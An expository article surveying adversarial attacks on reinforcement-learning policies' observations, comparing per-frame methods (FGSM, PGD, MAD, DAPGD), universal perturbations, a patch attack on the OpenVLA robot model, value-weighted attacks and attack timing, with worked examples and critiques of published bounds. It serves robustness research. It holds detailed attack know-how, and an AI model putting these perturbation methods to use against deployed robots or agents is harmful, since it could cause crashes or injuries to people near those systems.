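# Why attacks on reinforcement-learning policies do worse when they ignore system dynamics

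## How a trained policy is attacked through its observations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions from its observations is called its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and a tiny, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output.

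Researchers first studied this weakness in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed that policies trained to play Atari games have it too. In many of their tests, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the picture is stored as an ordinary 8-bit image.

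Their method attacked each frame of the game separately, as if it were a photograph to be misclassified. Later researchers have questioned whether this is good enough, because an agent's action in one frame affects every later frame.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a robot might have to walk from a bedroom to the kitchen door. The state $s$ is everything that affects what happens next, such as where the robot stands, which way it faces and where the walls are. At each time step $t$, the robot takes an action $a_t$ (step forward, turn left, turn right), receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state drawn from the transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. These probabilities are the system's dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a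 \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot earns a reward of 1 for the action that brings it to the door and 0 for every other action. If it arrives with its fifth action, at $t = 4$, the return is $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. If it arrives with its tenth, the return is about 0.387, and if it never arrives, the return is 0. The usual aim of training is to maximise the expected return, written $J(\pi)$.

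Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards when the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and then follows $\pi$. The advantage is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the robot is five actions from the door and its policy always takes the direct route, then $V = 0.656$. If it turns left first, it needs another action to turn back and reaches the door on its seventh action, for a return of 0.531, so the advantage of turning left is $0.531 - 0.656 = -0.125$.

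The last definition concerns where the agent spends its time. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give it in the form most later work uses, the discounted state distribution:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, p^\pi_t(s)$$

Here $p^\pi_t(s)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at time step $t$. So $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of a run that the agent spends in state $s$, with early steps weighted more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has weight 0.1, the second has weight 0.09, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. A room that the robot never enters has $d^\pi = 0$.

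### What the attacker can and cannot touch

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five points where an attacker could interfere with a reinforcement-learning system: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. The dispute here concerns only observations. The attacker targets a trained policy, called the victim, whose weights stay fixed. At each step, the attacker intercepts the true state $s$ and passes on a perturbed version $h(s)$, so the victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid h(s))$.

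An attack on a policy's observations leaves the environment unchanged, so the next state always follows from the true state and the chosen action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which formalised this setting, gives the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position. The car steers correctly for the position the GPS reports and crashes into a wall at its true position. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation therefore affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision. An attack on the dynamics, such as a shove or a patch of ice, alters the future even when the decision stays the same.

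Without a limit on $h$ the problem would be trivial, so the attacker has a budget $\epsilon$, the largest perturbation allowed. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the most common version, $\|h(s) - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single number in the observation, so the attacker may change every pixel or sensor reading, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The norm determines what kind of deception is possible. When Huang and colleagues instead limited the sum of all changes (the $\ell_1$ norm), the best perturbation in the game Pong changed a few pixels by a lot, creating a fake ball below the real one.

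Most of these attacks assume white-box access: the attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through the network. In a black-box attack the attacker lacks the weights, so Huang and colleagues computed perturbations against a separate policy trained on the same game and then used them on the victim. White-box access covers only the victim's network, so an attacker can have it without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities.

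### How far the victim's action has moved

To change the victim's behaviour "as much as possible", an attacker needs a measure of change between two probability distributions over actions. Two are standard. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs the logarithm of the ratio:

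$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose the robot would step forward, turn left or turn right with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and a perturbed camera image changes these to 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.7, and the KL divergence is about 1.22. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, uses the KL divergence to put an upper limit on the total variation distance, which here is 0.78.

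KL is often easier to compute. Policies for robot control usually output a bell curve around a preferred action. If the perturbation shifts only the curve's centre $\mu$ and not its spread $\Sigma$, the formula that Zhang and colleagues use reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu' - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu' - \mu)$, a scaled squared distance between the old and new preferred actions.

Neither measure includes rewards, so changing the action from "forward" to "left" scores the same in the middle of an empty room as at the top of a staircase.

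### One gradient step or many

The attacks find their perturbations with two methods from image classification. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced one of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its argument starts from a linear unit with weights $w$. If the attacker may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, the best perturbation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the effect on the output therefore grows with the number of inputs. The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take in four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, so a change of 0.001 to each could move a linear unit's output by about 28 times the average size of its weights.

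Deep networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the same trick to work on them. Given a loss $L$ that the attacker wants to raise, FGSM takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

For a classifier, $L$ measures the error on the correct label. A policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim plays well and used its most probable action $a^*$ as the label. The loss is then $-\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$, and raising it makes the victim less likely to take $a^*$.

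Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and corrects after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left( x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k)) \right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed set, which for an $\ell_\infty$ budget means clipping every number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it handles nonlinear networks better than FGSM does. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations.

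That result concerns how well PGD maximises a given $L$ and does not help in choosing $L$. Many attacks on reinforcement-learning policies use this same method but differ in the loss they use and the states at which they compute it.

### The test environments

Three families of simulated tasks recur in the experiments.

- Atari games run on an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The victim receives screen images and picks one of a few joystick moves.
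- MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and its locomotion tasks ask the victim to keep a jointed body moving. *Hopper* has one leg, *Walker2d* two and *Ant* four, while *HalfCheetah* is a flat, cheetah-like runner, as *SPRINQL* (2024) describes them. The observation is a list of joint positions and speeds. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, use budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two.
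- Habitat is a photorealistic indoor simulator. In its PointGoal task, which Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, set out, a virtual robot starts at a random spot and must reach given coordinates without a map. It can turn 10 degrees left or right, move forward 0.25 metres, or stop.

The damage one bad action can do depends partly on what ends an episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the software library that supplies many of these tasks, separates termination, where the state itself ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out. A Hopper that falls over terminates its episode and loses all later reward. HalfCheetah has no such termination rule, so when it stumbles it loses some speed but can recover.

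### The attacked policy

A victim that acts on perturbed observations behaves exactly like a different policy acting on true ones. Write

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid h(s))$$

and call $\pi_h$ the attacked policy. In true state $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid h(s)) P(s' \mid s, a)$, which is the same as $\sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s, a)$. The rewards depend on the true state and the action, so they match as well. Every possible run therefore has the same probability and the same return under either description. Zhang and colleagues speak of "merging" victim and attacker into one policy. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, make the same observation for a universal perturbation, a single fixed $\delta$ added to every frame, where $h(s) = s + \delta$.

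The equivalence requires that $h$ depend only on the current state and stay the same over time. Zhang and colleagues assume this and note that it holds for many published attacks. The attacker also can't induce any policy it likes, because $\pi_h$ can do in state $s$ only what $\pi$ would do somewhere within the budget around $s$. Even so, the reachable policies can be very bad. In a three-state example from the same paper, the attacker shows the victim the second state when it is in the first, and the first when it is in either of the others. The policy that was optimal without an attack then earns no reward. A policy that acts at random in all three states does as well as it did without the attack, because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

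Because the attack is itself a policy, all the definitions above apply to it. It has its own expected return $J(\pi_h)$, which the attacker wants to reduce, and its own state distribution. The state distribution makes this different from attacking an image classifier, where the pictures are a fixed collection. Fooling a classifier on one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so the attacker can treat the pictures as independent samples and add up the errors. Ying and colleagues point out that the frames reaching a navigating robot are not independent in this way. After one wrong turn in the corridor, the following images show the bathroom, which may not appear in any recording of the robot's normal behaviour. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the trajectory.

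The same difficulty had already come up in training policies. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) observed in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a new policy's return is hard to optimise directly because the states it visits depend on the policy in a complicated way. They used the states visited by the old policy instead, an approximation that is accurate when the two policies are close. An attacker who works from clean rollouts, meaning runs recorded with no attack on, makes the same substitution, but it is less justified because the small perturbation is meant to cause a large change in the policy.

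The loss from a wrong action changes too. The robot's wrong turn had an advantage of $-0.125$, assuming the robot would turn back at once. If the attacker causes the same left turn at every step, the robot spins on the spot, never reaches the door and loses the whole 0.656.

An attacker who ignores the dynamics may still do well if the budget is large enough to ruin the victim's action in every state, because it then hardly matters which states the victim reaches.

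### What else must the attacker know?

So the question in dispute is what an attacker needs beyond the victim's network. The literature contains four answers.

1. Nothing else. A per-frame attack changes the victim's action at the current observation as much as it can, without using rewards or dynamics; the standard version is maximal action difference (MAD).
2. The victim's own value function. A value-weighted attack uses it to find the actions and moments that cost the most, on the assumption that the attack stops after the current step.
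3. How the attacked policy fares over the whole episode. A trajectory-aware attack minimises the return of $\pi_h$ itself, which requires the states that policy visits and the value of its actions while the attack goes on.
4. A bad policy worth copying. A target-policy attack first chooses behaviour that would earn a low return and then perturbs each observation so that the victim imitates it.

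## The case for changing the action at every frame

The per-frame view rests on the assumption, which Huang and colleagues stated openly, that the victim plays well. If the victim's usual action is the best one available, no other action is better, so an attacker who knows nothing about the task can do harm just by making the victim do something else. The attacker can't accidentally help a perfectly optimal victim, because the attacked policy is itself a policy, and no policy earns more than the optimal one. The argument does not establish how far such an attack falls short of the greatest possible damage.

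### The Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues chose four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). DQN, or deep Q-network, estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. TRPO and A3C learn action probabilities directly. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the score over ten rollouts.

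DQN always plays the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves its output unchanged, and the gradient is zero. To compute the perturbation, the researchers therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, while the victim still played its top action.

The attack lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm. Policies trained with DQN were affected most, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Black-box attacks, which computed perturbations on a substitute policy, were weaker than white-box ones. They were weaker still when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but even then they significantly lowered the score in most games. None of the attacks in the comparison used rewards, so the experiment showed that per-frame attacks work but not whether another kind of attack works better.

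Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended DQN victims with ten PGD steps per frame and a budget of 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The average score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. Those are the lowest scores the two games allow, so even an attacker with complete knowledge of the dynamics could not have lowered them further.

### Maximal action difference

Huang's loss needs a single preferred action to serve as the label. A robot with continuous joint torques has no short list of actions to label, so Zhang and colleagues proposed maximal action difference (MAD), which compares the whole clean action distribution with the whole perturbed one:

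$$h(s) = \arg\max_{\|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

For Gaussian policies with fixed variance, this divides each squared shift by the victim's variance, so a shift counts for more in a joint that the victim normally controls precisely.

The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the clean observation, so the gradient there is also zero and a gradient method has no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues get round this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient steps. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their world, gives pseudocode for MAD that starts from a perturbation of zero, so in exact arithmetic the perturbation would never change.

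MAD is still a standard baseline. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares against it and calls it "reward- and cost-agnostic", meaning that it can disturb the victim strongly without being designed to cause any particular harm.

### Shifting the whole distribution

The most recent refinement of the per-frame idea comes from Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*. They object to attacks that draw one action from the victim's distribution and push the victim away from it. In a continuous action space, the victim can pick a neighbouring action that works just as well, and a single sample gives a noisy gradient. Their attack, DAPGD, instead maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

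$$D_B(p, q) = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(a)\, q(a)} \, da$$

For discrete actions, the integral becomes a sum. Identical distributions have distance 0. The distance is about 0.40 for the robot whose perturbed camera image makes it turn left instead of stepping forward.

Duan and colleagues compared DAPGD with seven attacks borrowed from image classification. The victim policies steered a simulated car with realistic dynamics through three navigation tasks: reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. The budget was 0.1, and each attack ran 50 or 100 gradient steps per observation, except FGSM, which takes only one. The table gives the average reward for the strongest setting of each attack.

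| Task | No attack | Plain PGD | Best of the seven | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.04 | 22.96 | 20.34 | 19.97 |
| Circle | 42.14 | 40.89 | 33.75 | 33.35 |
| Button | 9.15 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 5.38 |

The main result is a reward drop that is, on average, 18.67% larger than the best rival's. The margin varies widely by task, from about 4.8% on Circle and 6.5% on Goal to 44.7% on Button. The strongest rival on all three tasks was TPGD, which already maximises a KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs in image classification. Much of the gain over plain PGD therefore seems to come from comparing distributions, and only a little from the choice of distance between them.

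After the victims had trained against PGD, the average advantage rose to 25.38%. The researchers measured these drops from the victim's reward under the 50-step PGD attack instead of its clean reward, and this smaller baseline makes the percentages larger. On Circle, for example, the gap between DAPGD and the best rival was nearly the same with and without this training (37.94 and 38.04).

The seven rival attacks did not include MAD, which also uses the whole distribution and so doesn't have the flaw that DAPGD corrects. For bell curves with the same fixed spread, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so both peak at the same point and their gradients have the same sign everywhere. DAPGD can improve on MAD only where the spread of the victim's action distribution changes with the observation. Duan and colleagues found that the Bhattacharyya distance outperformed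 KL on the Button task at every number of steps they tried.

DAPGD also left the victims with 77% of their clean reward on Goal, 79% on Circle and 59% on Button. Every attack in the comparison used only the current frame, so the results don't show whether the victims kept this reward because they were robust or because the approach is limited. Several of the same researchers suspected the approach. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) criticized existing white-box attacks for ignoring temporal dynamics.

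### One perturbation for every frame

Computing a new perturbation at each step requires continuous access to the victim's camera feed. Ying and colleagues consider that unrealistic for a moving robot and study universal perturbations, which an attacker could apply by sticking a patch on the sensor. The per-frame idea carries over directly. The attacker records clean rollouts, pools all the frames, and looks for the single $\delta$ that makes the victim's preferred action least likely on average:

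$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[\pi(a^*(s) \mid s + \delta)\big], \qquad a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the victim always plays its top action, the attacker looks for a single perturbation that changes that action on as many recorded frames as possible. This is the standard method for making universal perturbations against image classifiers, with the victim's own choices as the labels.

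This "naive" attack averages over clean states rather than the states the victim will reach once disturbed, and it gives every frame the same weight regardless of how much the frame matters. Ying and colleagues use it as the baseline for their own methods.

A related attack works on much larger systems. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA, a robot policy, built on a large language model, that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 bins. Ordinary misclassification is nearly useless here, because pushing the output into the next bin changes the movement by only about 0.007. Their action-discrepancy attack, UADA, finds the end of the range farthest from the recorded action and pulls the output towards it. They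 reason that larger movements are more likely to be dangerous.

The attackers optimised a small, colourful patch on recorded robot data, without any reward signal. The attacks in the study, including UADA, raised task failure rates by up to 100% in simulation and 43% in the real world. A visible patch is a much looser constraint than a change of one brightness level, so these figures are weak evidence about small perturbations. In one white-box setting, a newer patch introduced in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) cut the victim's success rate to 2.75%, and UADA cut it further. UADA did worse than the newer patch on $\pi_0$, a different model whose weights the attackers had not used. In simulation, UADA cut success on that model only from 92.0% to 88.5%, while the newer patch cut it to 86.0%.

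### What the attacker can do without

These attacks take little computation or preparation. A white-box attacker using MAD needs the victim's weights, the current observation and a few gradient steps. The attacker doesn't have to build a simulator, train a second agent or make a trial run that might reveal the attack. The attacker also doesn't need the reward function, which the victim's owner may never have published. In the navigation tasks that Ying and colleagues study, for example, an outsider can see whether the robot arrives but not the reward it receives along the way.

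Two versions of the attack need additional access. A universal perturbation requires recordings of the victim policy running. The black-box attacks of Huang and colleagues require access to the training environment, where the attacker must train a substitute policy. An attacker with that much access could also use it to learn about rewards and dynamics.

An attack can also benefit from not using a value function, because value estimates are often poor. Zhang and colleagues designed MAD partly because a badly trained value network gives an attack no useful direction. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) directly compared attacks with and without a value network on teams of simulated predators chasing prey, perturbing both the predators' observations and their actions. One version of the attack followed the victims' value network, and another only pushed the actions away from the clean ones.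 Across 15 combinations of defended team and number of agents under attack, the second version left the team with the lower reward in 10.

The margins were small, at most about 6 points on rewards of roughly 115 to 315. Individual episodes varied by 65 to 105 points, so even averages over 2,500 episodes are uncertain by one or two points, and several of the 15 comparisons are too close to decide. A mixture of the two objectives beat each one alone in 12 cases, so the value network held useful information, but an attacker without it did only slightly worse.

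### What the total-variation bound says

The per-frame view also has a theorem behind it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for the strongest attack $h$ within the budget,

$$\max_s \big[V^\pi(s) - V^{\pi_h}(s)\big] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

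The loss of value is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state.

The proof starts from a bound by Achiam and colleagues on the difference in return between any two policies. One part of the bound covers the rewards the two policies would collect in the same states. If their action probabilities differ by a total variation of $D$, their expected rewards in one step differ by at most $2D \max|R|$. The other part accounts for the second policy reaching different states. Its denominator contains $(1-\gamma)^2$ because there are effectively $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at which the policy can deviate, and each deviation can reduce its reward over as many later steps.

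The published constant $\alpha$ is slightly too small for this argument because Zhang and colleagues drop a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the first part of the original bound. Restoring that factor gives $\alpha = 2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$.

For a typical discount factor of 0.99, the published formula gives $\alpha = 19{,}802 \max|R|$ and the corrected one gives $20{,}000 \max|R|$. But every return lies between $-100 \max|R|$ and $100 \max|R|$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than $200 \max|R|$. The theorem improves on that trivial limit only if the total variation stays below about 0.01 in every state. For the robot's perturbed camera image, where the total variation is 0.7, the bound allows a loss of about $13{,}900 \max|R|$, roughly 70 times the largest possible loss.

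The threshold of 0.01 corresponds to roughly one changed action over the effective horizon. Total variation is the smallest share of occasions on which two policies have to act differently, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the effective horizon is about 100 steps. In a sufficiently unforgiving environment, one wrong action can lose the entire return. The bound is even cruder for a DQN victim, because the total variation in each state is 0 if the attack leaves the top action unchanged and 1 if it doesn't. As soon as the attacker can flip the action in a single state, the theorem gives no useful bound.

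Even where the bound is informative, it helps the defender more than the attacker. It implies that a victim whose actions barely change can't lose much, and Zhang and colleagues used it to justify training victims whose actions stay stable under perturbation. But large changes in action don't necessarily do large damage. If the robot can reach the kitchen equally fast through either of two doors, an attack that switches it from one door to the other has a total variation of 1 and does no damage. The bound therefore doesn't justify maximising the change in actions, although Zhang and colleagues also cited it as a motivation for MAD, and Guo and colleagues read a similar bound for teams of agents as theoretical support for this approach.

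To cause a loss $L$, the attacker must change the action probabilities by at least $L/\alpha$ in some state. Since a change of about 0.01 may be enough for the maximum loss, this requirement gives the attacker no reason to prefer a change of 0.9 to one of 0.1.

Guo and colleagues offer some evidence that larger changes to the actions do more damage in practice, though their sample is small. They measured how far four attacks moved the actions of one well-trained team of three agents. When all three agents were under attack, ranking the attacks by how far they moved the actions gave the same order as ranking them by damage. Random noise on the observations moved the actions further than a gradient attack on the observations did, and it left a reward of 180.6, compared with 189.2 for the gradient attack.

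### When changing the action rescues the victim

Huang's method and MAD both push the victim away from its own action in every state. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) showed in Proposition 1 of *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in some environments no attack of this kind is the most damaging one, whichever optimal policy the victim follows.

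The proof uses a small grid world where one square gives a reward of +1, another gives −1, and reaching either ends the episode. Walls force every route to either square through a single green square, which the agent has to leave by moving right. Both the best and the worst policy therefore move right from the green square. A per-frame attack has to make that move less likely, which keeps the victim away from the −1 as well as the +1.

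The same thing can happen to the household robot. Suppose that the bedroom has one door, with the kitchen (+1) to its left and a staircase (−1) to its right, and that the robot reaches either with its fifth action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the clean return is 0.656. An attacker who changes the robot's action at every frame may keep it in the bedroom, which reduces the return to 0. An attacker who waits until the robot is through the door and then turns it right reduces the return to −0.656, which is the most damage possible and twice as much as the first attack does.

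A defender of the per-frame view can fairly reply that the grid world was built to make the point, and that the proposition proves only that such environments exist. Only experiments can show how often real tasks resemble them. The argument also assumes that the attack succeeds at the critical square. If the budget is too small to change a confident victim's action there, the victim passes through as usual, and the attack may still misdirect it later.

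The per-frame attack falls short in this example partly because of how the rewards are set. The worst outcome is falling down the stairs, which takes some competence because the robot has to leave the room first. In many tasks, simple failure is already the worst outcome. Without the staircase, a robot stuck in the bedroom earns 0, the minimum. In Pong, the victim only has to miss the ball. Per-frame attacks should therefore come closest to the optimum in tasks like these, and fall furthest behind where the victim's own skills could lead to a worse outcome than simple failure.

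The attacker could fix this by not attacking the frame at the door, but to recognise that frame it needs some estimate of each action's value.

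## The case for weighting the attack by the victim's own value function

Many victims come with a value estimate. Training a policy often involves fitting a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function or the Q-function. A DQN victim needs no separate critic because it chooses its actions by comparing Q-values. These values summarise what follows from each action, including the effects of the system's dynamics, so an attacker who has them can aim for mistakes that lose the victim a lot of reward without having to model the environment.

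### The critic attack

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack on this idea. They start from a difference between actions and image labels. Any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, but a policy has a worst action in each state, the one with the lowest Q-value. Huang's loss makes the best action less likely, and the victim may then switch to an action that is nearly as good. Pattanaik and colleagues instead make the worst action $a_w$ more likely, by minimising

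$$J(s) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s)$$

Against a victim with a short list of actions, the attack works as follows:

1. Compute the Q-values in the true state $s$ and find $a_w$.
2. Turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, and compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to the observation.
3. Move the observation against the gradient by several random distances, which gives several candidates $\tilde{s}$.
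4. Work out which action the victim would take on seeing each candidate.
5. Look up the Q-value of that action in the true state $s$, and keep the candidate with the lowest.

The attack lowered the reward more than Huang's attack did on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. A cruder version, which tried random perturbations and kept the one with the lowest Q-value in step 5, also lowered it more than Huang's attack. A third version followed the gradient for as many steps as the others took samples but skipped the check against the critic, and it did worse than random sampling. The check therefore seems to have mattered more than the gradient. This may not hold for images, because the observations in these tasks have only four and two numbers, respectively, and a few random samples cover such a small space well.

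### Scoring the misled action in the true state

When the victim's actions are continuous, the attacker can't search a list of them, so it follows the critic's gradient back through the policy network. It should minimise $Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$, the value of the misled action in the state where the victim really is. Minimising $Q(\tilde{s}, \pi(\tilde{s}))$ instead can produce a weak attack. Suppose a robot is in the bedroom and the attacker shows it a picture taken at the top of the stairs. This second value is low because the top of the stairs is a dangerous place, but the robot isn't there, so it may just back away and lose a little time.

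For continuous actions, Pattanaik and colleagues used the full gradient of $Q(s, \pi(s))$:

$$\nabla_s Q = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}$$

The term $\partial Q / \partial s$ measures how the value would change if the robot were somewhere else, which no attack on observations can bring about. Only the other term describes the effect of misleading the policy. Zhang and colleagues called this a "glitch" and held the true state fixed:

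$$s_{k+1} = \Pi\big(s_k - \eta \, \nabla_{s_k} Q(s, \pi(s_k))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. They found the corrected attack more successful. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) make the same choice explicitly in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, where their attacks score a false observation $\tilde{s}$ by $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}[Q(s,a)]$.

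PPO, a popular training algorithm, learns $V(s)$ but no Q-function, so its critic can't score an action. When Zhang and colleagues ran a "critic" attack on PPO victims as a baseline, they minimised $V(\tilde{s})$, although they explain in the same paper why that is the wrong target. The attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d, but such results are weak evidence against value-weighted attacks.

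### Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues had two reasons besides poor training to distrust the training critic. Its gradient misleads an attacker if its output changes erratically under small changes to its input. The victim also doesn't use its critic after training, so a test that relies on the critic measures something besides the policy.

Their alternative, Robust Sarsa, learns a new Q-function for the finished policy. The attacker records clean rollouts and cuts them into pieces $(s, a, r, s', a')$: a state, an action, the reward, the next state and the next action. (Sarsa, an older learning algorithm, takes its name from this sequence.) A network $Q$ then learns by minimising

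$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes the values consistent with each other, meaning that the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what the victim does next. The second, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, penalises sharp changes in $Q$ between an action and its close neighbours, for example those within 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1.

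The penalty is there because the rollouts contain only the victim's own actions. Without it, the network can have steep slopes near those actions that don't correspond to any real loss, and a gradient attack would follow them. But the smoothing also understates the danger where a slightly different action really is disastrous.

Zhang and colleagues report that Robust Sarsa sometimes does much better than the attack that uses the training critic. Qiaoben and colleagues later compared the two on four locomotion tasks, and Robust Sarsa was stronger on all but Hopper. But the victim's files aren't enough for this attack, because the attacker also has to run the victim in its environment and observe the rewards.

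### Choosing the moment

An attacker can also use value estimates to choose when to strike. The early work on timing aimed to perturb fewer frames, partly because an attack on every frame is easier to detect.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked a policy that played Pong. They perturbed a frame only when the victim's value function, computed on the clean frame, exceeded 1.4. A high value means the victim is about to score, so a mistake then does the most harm. This attack used about 120 perturbations per episode and was much more effective than a blind attack on every tenth frame, which used about 125. They also found that computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. This saves computation, but the attacker still perturbs every frame.

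Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treated timing as an optimisation problem. An episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to search, so they used a rule of thumb. The attacker strikes when the victim strongly prefers one action, that is, when

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \ge \beta$$

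In Pong, the victim's preference for one action over another is weak while the ball is far away and strong when the paddle is about to meet it. In five Atari games, an attack timed to moments of strong preference did as much damage on average as an attack on every step, while perturbing only 25% of the steps. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) later chose frames by the entropy of the victim's action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. They fooled a DQN policy for Breakout by attacking about 1% of the frames.

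A policy's strong preference for one action is only a rough sign that the choice matters a lot. A robot that can reach the kitchen through either of two equally good doors may still always choose the same one. DQN victims have no action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues apply a softmax to $Q/T$ with temperature $T = 1$, and the result depends on the scale of the rewards.

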